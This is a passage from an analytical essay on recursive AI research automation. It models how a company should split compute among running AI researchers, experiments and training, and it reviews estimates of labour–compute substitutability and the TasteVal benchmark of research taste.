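*R* = [*a* × labour<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *a*) × experiments<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

The weight *a* measures the importance of labour, and σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Suppose again that labour is *A* × *s* × *C* and experiments are (1 − *s*) × *C*. The one-chip test then requires:

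*a* × *A*<sup>ρ</sup> × *s*<sup>ρ−1</sup> = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *s*)<sup>ρ−1</sup>

Rearranging this gives the ratio of researcher chips to experiment chips:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = [*a*/(1 − *a*)]<sup>σ</sup> × *A*<sup>σ−1</sup>

Because *a* and σ are constants, the ratio is proportional to *A*<sup>σ−1</sup>. If σ is above 1, AI labour can readily replace experiments, so the company should use more of its chips for researchers as software improves. If σ is below 1, experiments become the scarce input, and the company should move chips to them.

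If ρ is −0.155, σ is about 0.87. If the best share of compute for researchers is 20% at first, the company has one researcher chip for every four experiment chips, a ratio of 0.25. A 1,000-fold gain in *A* multiplies this ratio by 1,000<sup>−0.134</sup>, or about 0.40, which lowers it to 0.099. The best share is then about 9%.

The company uses fewer than half as many chips as before to run AI researchers, but each chip supplies 1,000 times as much labour, so total research labour still grows about 450-fold. Experiment compute grows by only 14%.

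This calculation assumes that better software doesn't increase the number of useful experiments per chip. If software gains reduced the compute needed for each experiment as fast as they reduced the compute needed for each AI researcher, the two effects would cancel out and the best share would stay at 20%, whatever the value of σ. The number of useful experiments per chip can also fall if researchers need near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu count these by dividing the compute available for experiments by the compute used for training, so the number falls as training runs grow. If training compute also grew tenfold, each chip would support only a tenth as many near-frontier experiments, and the best share in the example would fall further, to about 7%.

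Forecasters often leave out these shifts. The AI Futures Model takes the division of compute as given, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds experiment compute constant while AI labour grows with software. These simplifications matter more the more a company could speed up its progress by changing how it divides its compute.

When experiments are the limit, that loss has a simple bound. Suppose a company keeps *s* at 20% after the best share has fallen below that level. It has at least as much labour as it would at the best share, so its only disadvantage is having fewer experiments. Moving every researcher chip to experiments would raise experiment compute from 80% of the total to 100%, so the company always achieves at least 80% of the attainable pace. In general, a company that keeps a fixed share *s* eventually loses at most the fraction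 *s* of the attainable pace.

The next table continues the example with ρ = −0.155 and assumes that the pace is proportional to *R*.

| Gain in software efficiency so far | Best share | Pace lost by holding *s* at 5% | Pace lost by holding *s* at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 16% | 0% |
| 1,000-fold | 9% | 2% | 5% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 4% | less than 1% | 12% |
| Without limit | approaches 0% | approaches 5% | approaches 20% |

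At first, the 5% share provides too few AI researchers, but software improvements gradually correct this by letting the same chips supply more labour. In the running example with σ = 1, by contrast, the 5% share reduces the pace by 30% however good the software gets. A small fixed share is therefore a worse mistake if extra labour stays valuable than if experiments become the bottleneck.

When σ is below 1, a wrong division of compute slows progress only a little relative to the best attainable pace, but that pace itself has a ceiling. In an example from Forethought with ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

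### Training now or later

Training compute also affects the loop, because the company needs to train better models to get better AI researchers. But the one-chip test is harder to apply to training, because an extra chip for AI researchers or experiments speeds up software progress immediately, while an extra chip for training helps only once the new model is ready. The value of that training chip depends on when the company wants the model.

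Suppose a company wants the most capable model possible in exactly one year, and all its chips can do either research or training. Software efficiency doubles every three months while the chips do research and stays the same while they train the model, so the final model's effective compute depends on the efficiency at the start of the training run.

The company should do all its research at the start of the year and then train, so that the whole training run benefits from the improved software. Postponing training by a week raises software efficiency by a little over 5% but shortens the run by a week. This is worthwhile if a week is less than about 5% of the time left for training. The company should therefore start training when the remaining time equals the doubling time of software efficiency divided by the natural logarithm of 2, which is 4.3 months here.

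So the company should spend 7.7 months on research and 4.3 months on training. By the time training starts, software efficiency has risen 5.9-fold, so the run is worth about 25 months of training with the original software. Training for the whole year without any research would have given only 12 months' worth.

The complete switch from research to training follows from assuming that the rate of software progress is proportional to research compute. If extra research compute brought diminishing returns, the company would do research and training at the same time for part of the year, but would still do most of the research early.

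The best share of compute for training depends heavily on the deadline. With a deadline one year away, training takes 36% of the compute. With a deadline two years away, the company would research for 19.7 months and train for the same 4.3 months, so training would take only 18%. With a deadline four months away, it would train from the first day and do no research.

None of these deadlines is obviously the right one. If the company followed two one-year plans in a row, the model it trained in the second year would have effective compute equivalent to about 150 months of training with the original software. A single two-year plan would give about 410 months' worth, but the company would have no new model at the end of the first year. That model could have earned money and supplied better AI researchers for the second year, and the illustration leaves out both benefits. Aiming to reach a given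 capability in the shortest time doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the capability.

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the whole economy, a planner divides compute between training and running AI systems without a single deadline. The planner maximises the value of everything people consume over time, with later consumption counting for less. This goal defines the "optimal" division, but that division depends on how heavily the planner discounts the future. An AI company racing its rivals may also have goals quite different from this planner's.

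*GATE* also treats training as continuous, so the planner adds compute to the largest training run a little at a time. Epoch AI argues that this is a reasonable simplification because developers train and update models in many overlapping stages. But continuous training doesn't remove the problem of when to start a run. If the company in the one-year example could use each software improvement as soon as it arrived, even during a run, it would still do best to research for 7.7 months and then train for 4.3.

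The timing problem concerns how much compute goes to research, and has less effect on how to divide that compute. Whitfill and Wu separate the two decisions in a similar way. In their model, a company plans how much training, customer use and research it wants over time, then finds the cheapest mix of human labour and compute for that amount of research. When AI systems supply the labour, choosing *s* is part of the second decision. Whatever the deadline, the company wants as much software progress as possible from its research compute.

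If training raised output immediately, the one-chip test could cover all three uses. Epoch AI proposes that an AI system's output is proportional to the compute used to run it, multiplied by a power of its training compute. It estimates the exponent at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, doubling training compute would raise output about as much as running twice as many copies. One reason is that developers can train a smaller model on more data without losing quality, and the smaller model needs less computation for each token, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains.

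With a power of 1, the company should use equal amounts of compute for training AI researchers and running them. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about AI companies in general (quoted in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*). When experiments are included, with α = 0.3 and ζ = 0.6, the best division is 25% for running AI researchers, 25% for training them and 50% for experiments. With a power of 2, the upper end of the range in *GATE*, it is 20%, 40% and 40%. The ratio of compute for experiments to compute for running AI researchers is 2:1 in both cases, so *s* is one third.

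Epoch AI expects the trade between training and running models to work over a few orders of magnitude at most, because no number of copies can make up for a model that is too weak for the task. The three-way division also leaves out the months before training yields any benefit, the delay that made the choice of deadline matter. Tadepalli leaves the problem of dividing compute among all its uses at once to future research.

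### Memory limits, idle chips and the cost of switching

In the formulas, a company can divide compute into pieces of any size and move it instantly. Real chips are less flexible. To run even one copy of a leading model, a company needs enough chips to hold the whole model in memory, which takes a few dozen according to Epoch AI. Many copies can then share those chips, but each needs extra memory to keep track of the text it is working on. Labour therefore doesn't rise in proportion to the number of chips. The first few chips yield nothing, and later ones may run out of memory while they still have processing power to spare.

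Memory can also limit how much a gain in *A* increases AI labour. An improvement that halves the calculations per token but leaves memory use unchanged may not let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Labour per chip then grows more slowly than the formula assumes, so if σ is below 1, the best share also falls more slowly.

Chips also spend time idle. An AI researcher may have little to do while it waits for an experiment to finish, and experiment chips may sit unused while researchers decide what to test next. If the chips running AI researchers were idle half the time whatever the division, the best share in the running example would still be one third, though progress would be 19% slower. But idle time probably depends on the division. Adding researchers lengthens the queue for experiment chips, which makes an extra researcher less valuable than the formula implies and lowers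 the best share. Having too few researchers may leave experiment chips idle, which raises the best share.

Specialised chips also lose value when the company switches them between uses. If every chip loses half its value, then in the running example, moving a chip from experiments to researchers is worthwhile only if *s* is below 20%, and moving one the other way is worthwhile only if *s* is above 50%. Between those values, the company does best to leave its existing chips where they are and change the share through its next purchases. By chance, this is also roughly the range in which a wrong share slows the pace by no more than 5%.

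Finally, some delays don't depend on the division of compute. Ord stresses the importance of generation time, the time each pass around the feedback loop takes. The growth equation assumes that every software gain immediately produces better AI researchers or more of them, but a new model takes months to train. If a milestone needed 14 months of software progress at the best share, followed by a three-month training run, it would arrive after 17 months. At a 5% share it would arrive after 23 months, which is 1.35 times as long, compared with 1.43 times without the training run.

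## How far can extra AI labour stand in for experiment compute?

If software gains don't reduce the compute each experiment needs, a fixed stock of chips can supply ever more AI labour but hardly any more experiments. How much the extra labour can speed up research then depends on how easily it replaces experiments, which the elasticity of substitution (σ) measures, and on how much experiments matter at the start.

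### The ceiling on extra labour

Let θ be the weight on experiments in the general formula for research input (*R*), and measure labour, experiments and *R* as multiples of their starting values:

*R* = [(1 − θ) × labour<sup>ρ</sup> + θ × experiments<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

At the start all three equal 1, and 1% more experiments raises *R* by θ per cent. In that sense, θ is the share of research output that experiments account for. Now hold experiments at 1 and let labour grow. If ρ is negative, labour<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks as labour grows. With ρ = −0.2, it is about 0.25 after a 1,000-fold increase in labour and 0.06 after a million-fold increase. With unlimited labour the first term vanishes, which leaves:

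highest possible *R* = θ<sup>1/ρ</sup>

With θ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, this is 0.5<sup>−5</sup>, or 32.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour (θ = 0.5) | Ceiling (θ = 0.5) | Ceiling (θ = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32-fold | none | none |
| −0.155 | 0.87 | 13-fold | 87-fold | 14-fold |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10-fold | 32-fold | 7.6-fold |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9-fold | 5.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8-fold | 4-fold | 2.3-fold |
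| −1 | 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |

When ρ is only slightly negative, the pace of research approaches its ceiling slowly. With ρ = −0.2 and θ = 0.5, the first doubling of labour raises the pace by 40%, and doubling labour again after it has grown 1,000-fold still raises the pace by 14%. With ρ = −1 and the same θ, ten times the labour already makes research 1.8 times as fast, and the maximum is 2 times.

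Most of the debate is about ρ, but θ also matters a great deal, as the last column shows. Many calculations set θ at 0.5 for convenience. Ho and Whitfill use spending weights that put it at two thirds, which lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32-fold to less than eightfold.

The ceiling applies when the number of experiments is fixed. If software gains reduced the compute needed for each experiment as fast as they reduced the compute needed for AI labour, there would be no ceiling, whatever the value of ρ.

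Whitfill and Wu work out how σ affects the loop when the compute needed per experiment doesn't fall. If σ is above 1, progress eventually depends almost entirely on labour, and the loop speeds up as long as α + ζ is greater than β. The running example easily meets that condition, since α + ζ is 0.9 and β is 0.4, although the same values give a fading loop when σ is exactly 1. If σ is below 1, the loop may speed up for a while, but it fades near the ceiling unless β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

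### What companies' spending reveals about σ

Until 2025, people who argued about σ in AI research had to borrow estimates from other industries. In the passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. With θ = 0.5, that estimate implies a ceiling of about sixfold. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, reports hearing that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about twofold to 100-fold.

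Whitfill and Wu made an estimate from AI companies themselves. Their data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They assume that AI systems did none of the research labour in those years and that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted. The mix should then follow prices:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

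If the price of compute halves relative to wages, σ is zero if companies give each researcher no more compute than before, and about 2.6 if they give each researcher six times as much. Whitfill and Wu fit this equation to 27 company-years, with a separate constant for each company, and find a σ of 2.58. That would make labour and compute strong substitutes, with no ceiling on how far extra labour could raise research output while compute stayed fixed.

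They then replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. To count these, they again divide research compute by training compute, but multiply the result by a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller trials. If trials at a thousandth of full size are good enough, the constant is 1,000. With experiments in place of compute, the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. σ can't be negative in the formula, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour without extra experiments adds nothing.

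A made-up example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a company gives each researcher 100 times as much of it. A tenfold fall in the price of compute has led to a hundredfold rise in its use, so σ is 2. But suppose the company's largest training run has also grown 1,000-fold. A near-frontier experiment now takes 1,000 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much, and each researcher can run only a tenth as many. A hundredfold rise in the price of these experiments has led to a tenfold fall in their number, so σ is 0.5.

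In both readings, the company spends a growing share of its money on compute. This suggests that it is substituting compute for labour if what it buys is getting cheaper, but that it can't do without what it buys if that is getting more expensive. In a third reading, better software reduces the compute that a useful experiment needs. If the reduction were 100-fold in this example, each researcher would run 10,000 times as many experiments at a thousandth of the price, and σ would be about 1.3.

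Whitfill and Wu repeated their analysis with different samples and methods. The first number in brackets is the standard error, and the second is a simulated error that accounts for uncertainty in the data.

| Sample or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34; 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18; 0.42) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67; 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46; 0.57) |
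| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45; 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13; 0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56; 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28; 0.42) |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10; 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12; 0.16) |
| Using local wages to isolate price changes | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this is true only of the right-hand column. A different measure of compute prices lowers the left-hand estimate from well above 1 to 0.89, which brings back a ceiling, though a high one of roughly 300-fold with θ = 0.5. The right-hand column is also less conclusive than it looks, because with the larger error, a rough 95% interval around the main estimate reaches 0.72, close to the manufacturing figure.

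The quality of the data is a bigger problem than the sample size. The staff figures don't separate researchers from other employees. Most of the wage figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek come from sources such as job adverts and salary websites, and the choice of chip for each company and year involves guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year.

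This assumption makes the near-frontier estimate especially unreliable. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and only changes in staff numbers can affect the estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Their main argument for preferring the near-frontier version is that adding training compute to the equation should make no difference if the simple version is right. The assumption weakens this argument too. Since they calculated research compute from training compute, adding training compute would probably change the result even if the simple version were right.

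The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments and other unreleased training taking the rest. An error that stayed the same every year wouldn't affect σ, but nobody has shown that the ratio was stable.

Whitfill and Wu are among Cunningham's co-authors. Their joint paper calls the pair's findings on σ inconclusive and says it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a short note, Cunningham and Whitfill list experiments among several possible bottlenecks and don't consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming. The two estimates are therefore better seen as showing how much depends on the definition of an experiment than as measurements of σ.

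### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Davidson doubts that we can learn much about AI research from estimates made in other industries. Those estimates typically come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers rather than smarter or faster ones, and intelligence and speed matter a lot in research.

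Estimates over longer periods also tend to give values of ρ closer to zero. Davidson borrows an explanation from the economist Charles Jones. In the short run, a factory can't do much with extra workers unless it gets extra machines, but over the years people invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and machines. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might make this adjustment in days or weeks.

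He also expects companies to choose whichever route to better AI needs the least compute. They might extrapolate from small trials, design better experiments, or improve the software around a model instead of the model itself. If any one of these routes remains available, a shortage of compute for the others matters less. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which one easy route isn't enough. Suppose a system has to run two processes, its total compute use is the sum of theirs, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. If both use the same amount at first, cutting that process's compute use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Progress can therefore speed up briefly and then stall until the other process improves.

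Davidson's own estimate of ρ rests mainly on his view of how high the ceiling is, so it isn't separate evidence for a high ceiling. Based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, he finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible. With θ set at 0.5, he concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The estimate also depends on θ, since with θ at two thirds, a 30-fold ceiling would require a ρ of about −0.12.

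He argues that the value of ρ, within his range, makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Under the formula, the difference seems to appear sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, the pace is 32 times the starting pace if ρ is 0 and ten times if ρ is −0.2. With 100,000 times the labour, those figures rise to 316 and 20.

Davidson also argues that unlimited AI labour could in principle replace compute completely, because researchers could work through an experiment's calculations in their heads. This doesn't help a company with a fixed stock of chips, since its AI researchers run on the same chips and would need far more compute to work through a training run in their heads than to carry it out.

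He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, even allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defined such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year without more hardware. He described the note, from April 2025, as rough.

### What the growth of compute since 2012 implies

In the online discussion of Forethought's note, one commenter made a stronger argument against a very negative ρ. The commenter said that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom, while research labour had grown by only three or four. If the two inputs were poor substitutes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for both to be valuable today after such unequal growth.

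Suppose θ is 0.5 today, and that an earlier period had 10<sup>8</sup> times less compute and 1,000 times less labour. Under the formula, doubling the number of researchers then would have raised the pace of progress by less than 1% if ρ = −0.4, and by about 10% if ρ = −0.155. The commenter thinks extra researchers would clearly have helped even when compute was much scarcer, which counts against −0.4 but not against −0.155. Also, if labour substitutes poorly for compute, companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but that share has grown.

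Another participant replied that compute had become cheaper relative to wages by many orders of magnitude, so its use should have grown faster than labour unless the two were perfect complements. Unequal growth is therefore weak evidence about σ unless it is compared with the change in prices. This correction is fair, but the point about budgets still holds. Davidson accepted the original argument and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2 in the simple version of the formula.

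He also pointed out that the argument is much weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so a company can't run many more experiments at, say, 1% of the size of its largest run than it could a decade ago. Davidson guesses the number has fallen slightly, while research labour has grown perhaps tenfold after allowing for duplicated effort and falling average quality. With a tenfold change in labour and ρ = −0.4, experiments become more of a bottleneck, but extra researchers are still useful. That looks roughly like the present, so the historical record doesn't rule out strong complementarity between labour and near-frontier experiments. Rising spending on compute fits this version too, because companies have to buy more just to keep the number of such experiments constant.

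The first of Davidson's two arguments against the near-frontier version is that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed as their number fell, and it didn't. The strength of this argument depends on how far the number fell, which is uncertain. Davidson believes that OpenAI's largest training runs used far less than 10% of its compute in 2015 and use a larger share now. But if final training runs took only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024, the number may have fallen only slightly, and the growth in labour could have made up for it.

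His second argument is that researchers may be able to learn from experiments that are ever smaller relative to the largest run. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports research from the University of Chicago's XLab that suggests otherwise, at least for the most valuable ideas. The algorithmic improvements that raise capabilities most at large scale also took the most compute to find and validate.

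Commenters on a related essay gave reasons to expect this. Researchers couldn't have developed tool use or step-by-step reasoning with models the size of GPT-2, which are too weak to show whether the methods work. Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. One commenter guessed that companies usually test new training methods with at least 1% of the final run's compute. On the other hand, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from research at a much smaller scale and has remained useful as models have grown.

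A company can also run more near-frontier experiments by making its frontier training run smaller. The essay suggests that this run could be about 1,000 times smaller than the company's compute allows, and estimates that the company would give up the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The same chips could then run 1,000 times as many near-frontier experiments. Near the ceiling, *R* is almost proportional to the number of experiments, so a company with abundant AI labour might soon recover what it gave up. Near-frontier experiments are therefore a hard limit only if lessons learned at the smaller size also fail to carry over when the company scales up again.

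### Surveys on working with less compute

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, cite two informal polls in which researchers guessed how compute affects their speed. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times the compute would make a person's research 1.2 to 2 times as fast, towards the upper end of that range. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median was 1.18 times. The six also guessed how fast they would be with a tenth of their compute, and the median was 60% of their present speed, with answers from 20% to 100%.

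Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% because they expected research at leading companies to depend more heavily on compute. The 40% is therefore their assumption rather than a survey result.

Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated from the 40% figure to estimate the effect of much faster researchers. If everyone at a company worked 30 times as fast with the same chips, each person would do 30 months' work in a calendar month, but the chips would run only one month's worth of experiments. Each month of work would therefore get a thirtieth of the usual compute. They estimated that this would cut progress per month of work to 22% of normal. Thirty months of work at that rate gives 6.6 months of progress, so they put the speed-up at about sevenfold.

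If each tenfold cut in compute leaves 40% of the pace, a 30-fold cut leaves about 26%, so progress would be nearly eight times as fast. This result depends heavily on the assumed 40%. The original median of 60% would give a speed-up of about 14-fold. The lowest answer from the six researchers gives less than threefold, and the highest gives the full 30-fold. In the running example, where ζ is 0.6, a tenth of the compute leaves 25% of the pace, and the speed-up is about fourfold.

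The Slack answers also suggest some complementarity, since a tenfold cut in compute slows research more than a tenfold increase speeds it up. A ρ of about −0.58 and a θ of 0.12 fit both medians. Although this ρ is strongly negative, extra labour could still speed up research by up to about 37-fold, because experiments account for a small share of output at the start. Six people's guesses can't establish either value, but they illustrate why an estimate of ρ is of little use without an estimate of θ.

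Kokotajlo and Lifland also use a survey from March 2024, in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. They estimated that overall AI progress would be 1.5 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of about five. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this mean to estimate the speedup in software progress alone, because they attribute about half of current progress to training compute.

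The formula gives this tenfold gain for 900 times the labour when θ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2. But doubling the lowest and highest answers in the same way implies values of ρ from about −0.6 to slightly above zero, which covers nearly every position in the debate. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own method gives a higher figure for the same scenario, 21-fold, because they multiply the sevenfold gain from speed by three for the extra copies. Their full estimate for a superhuman AI researcher also includes adjustments for skill and lack of diversity.

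### The slow-corporation argument

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, the essay that suggested smaller training runs, explores the value of extra labour by first imagining less of it. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of researcher time.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
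| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has expanded quickly | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as humans, so they get 50 years of working time in a calendar year. The author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so the author expects it to speed up progress at least tenfold, with a best guess of 20-fold. If SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp would hardly be faster than NormalCorp,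 there would have to be some reason why the returns to labour drop off just above the level of today's companies.

The argument allows for duplicated effort by cutting the staff by only four fifths in one case but making it 50 times larger in the other. With the author's penalties for parallel work, the effective size of the staff changes about threefold in each case. Speed also changes 50-fold, so effective labour becomes about 150 times smaller or larger, ignoring differences in quality.

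But the substitution formula isn't symmetric in the way the argument needs. If θ is 0.5 at NormalCorp and ρ is 0, a 150-fold cut in labour makes progress 12 times slower, and a 150-fold increase makes it 12 times faster. If ρ is −0.2 instead, the cut makes progress 22 times slower but the increase makes it only seven times faster. With ρ at −0.5, the figures are 44 and 3.4. Someone who believes in a compute bottleneck can therefore accept that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still expect only modest gains at AutomatedCorp. The author considers a similar objection, using the example of a wheat farm where 100 times less water would ruin the harvest but 100 times more would barely improve it.

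The author replies that nothing suggests labour and compute happen to be in balance now. Compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet without making either input worthless. This is the earlier historical argument again, with the same weakness if near-frontier experiments are what count. The author also imagines aliens who have as much compute as humans, but whose researchers are 50 times slower and no better than our median. A human AI company would be to them what AutomatedCorp is to us. They would be wrong to conclude that extra labour would hardly help, and humans may be wrong about this too.

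Davidson answers that the aliens could tell whether compute was their bottleneck. If it wasn't, they would have no use for more, because they couldn't write code fast enough to use the chips they already had. Human researchers do ask for more compute, which is evidence that experiments already limit them. But he concedes that the aliens would probably benefit from more compute, for example by automatically testing huge numbers of designs. He thinks the alien case is probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though not decisive.

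The two steps may also differ for other reasons. A week is an awkwardly short time for a project, so SlowCorp loses more than the cut in its hours suggests. Having a few excellent researchers may matter more than raising everyone else to their level. One commenter notes that AI companies have adapted their methods to their present mix of people and chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each researcher and would do badly with today's methods, but a company that had always had that mix would have automated far more of its testing. Each of these points lowers SlowCorp's expected progress without raising AutomatedCorp's, so the tenfold handicap probably overstates the gain in the other direction. The thought experiment makes it hard to maintain that extra labour has almost no value, but it is too imprecise to show whether the gain is sevenfold or 20-fold.

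### How managers could help to measure σ

Randomised trials inside AI companies would measure σ more directly, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest making them cheaper by using AI labour in place of human labour. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

The answers would reveal σ, because the product of the first two gains equals the third if σ is 1, falls short of it if σ is below 1, and exceeds it if σ is above 1. However, the differences are small. Suppose θ is 0.5 and doubling both inputs doubles progress. With ρ = −0.2, doubling either input alone multiplies progress by 1.40, and the product is 1.95 instead of 2. Even with ρ = −1, it is 1.78. Managers could not guess precisely enough to detect such differences. Asking about ten times the researchers and ten times the compute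 would work better, because the product would then be 7.7 with ρ = −0.2 and 3.3 with ρ = −1, compared with 10 if σ is 1.

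## Can better-chosen experiments get round a fixed compute budget?

The ceilings on how much extra labour can speed up research assume that researchers learn the same amount from every experiment. A company with a fixed stock of chips could exceed them by learning more from each experiment, either by wasting less compute or by choosing better things to test.

### More labour or more knowledge per experiment

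Suppose a company's chips can run 20 trials a month, and one of them usually leads to an improvement. Ten times as many coders would get each trial ready sooner, but if the chips are already busy, the company would still run 20 trials and find one improvement. If someone with better research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, picked the trials, two of the 20 might succeed, which would double progress on the same chips.

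A model can represent taste as a factor *T* that multiplies experiments:

*R* = [(1 − θ) × labour<sup>ρ</sup> + θ × (*T* × experiments)<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

With unlimited labour, the highest possible *R* is now *T* × θ<sup>1/ρ</sup>. If θ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, tripling *T* raises the ceiling from 32-fold to 96-fold. The AI Futures Model instead multiplies the combined output of labour and experiments by taste, which gives the same ceiling. Taste also matters more as labour becomes abundant. In this example, doubling *T* raises the pace by 40% at the starting point and doubles it near the ceiling.

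Kokotajlo and Lifland use similar reasoning to answer an objection based on Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process that can't be sped up limits how fast the whole process can go. If coding and running experiments takes half of researchers' time and can't go faster, making decisions instantly could at most double the number of experiments. But if each experiment is worth five times as much, progress can still be up to ten times as fast.

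A higher ceiling doesn't guarantee that the loop accelerates. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so taste has to keep improving along with software. If *T* grows in proportion to *A*<sup>τ</sup> and the compute needed per experiment stays fixed, the growth rate in the running example is proportional to *A*<sup>α+ζτ−β</sup>. This rate holds steady if τ is 1/6, which means that taste doubles with every 64-fold gain in *A*. If labour is already so abundant that only experiments limit progress, the growth rate is proportional to *A*<sup>τ−β</sup>, and taste has to double with every 5.7-fold gain in *A* to keep it steady.

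Taste may also depend on experiments, because researchers develop it largely by seeing what works, and some of what they learn goes out of date as methods change. A company that can't run many experiments may therefore find it harder to improve its researchers' taste, unless AI systems learn more from each result than people do.

### How TasteVal separates taste from coding

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how quickly AI systems' taste was improving. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) introduced a benchmark for part of that taste, which measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results on a problem it is given.

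The benchmark divides the work between two AI systems. The model under test is the Researcher, which describes each experiment in words but can't write or run code. The Coder, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment and reports the results without suggesting what to do next. A third AI system rejects the Researcher's descriptions if they dictate code or are too vague to follow, and a fourth checks the Coder's reports for research advice and leaked test scores.

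The eight tasks cover work such as choosing training data, training language models, fine-tuning them and making them resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, but they published a similar one that they didn't use. In that task, the Researcher must select 500 million tokens of text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small model on the selection, and the score depends on how well this model predicts high-quality text in all nine languages.

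Each attempt has 40 hours of computing time on one H100 and must finish within 120 hours of real time. The Researcher can run only one experiment at a time, and its thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and limits. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand, and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

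The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing time to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing time each attempt in a pair took to reach the weaker attempt's final score, then average the ratios over six attempts per task and over the tasks. This comparison doesn't work for models far from the human level, so they compare those models with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the results into human units.

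They tested 20 models released from 2023 to 2026. The table shows a selection.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human attempt | 1 | 1 |
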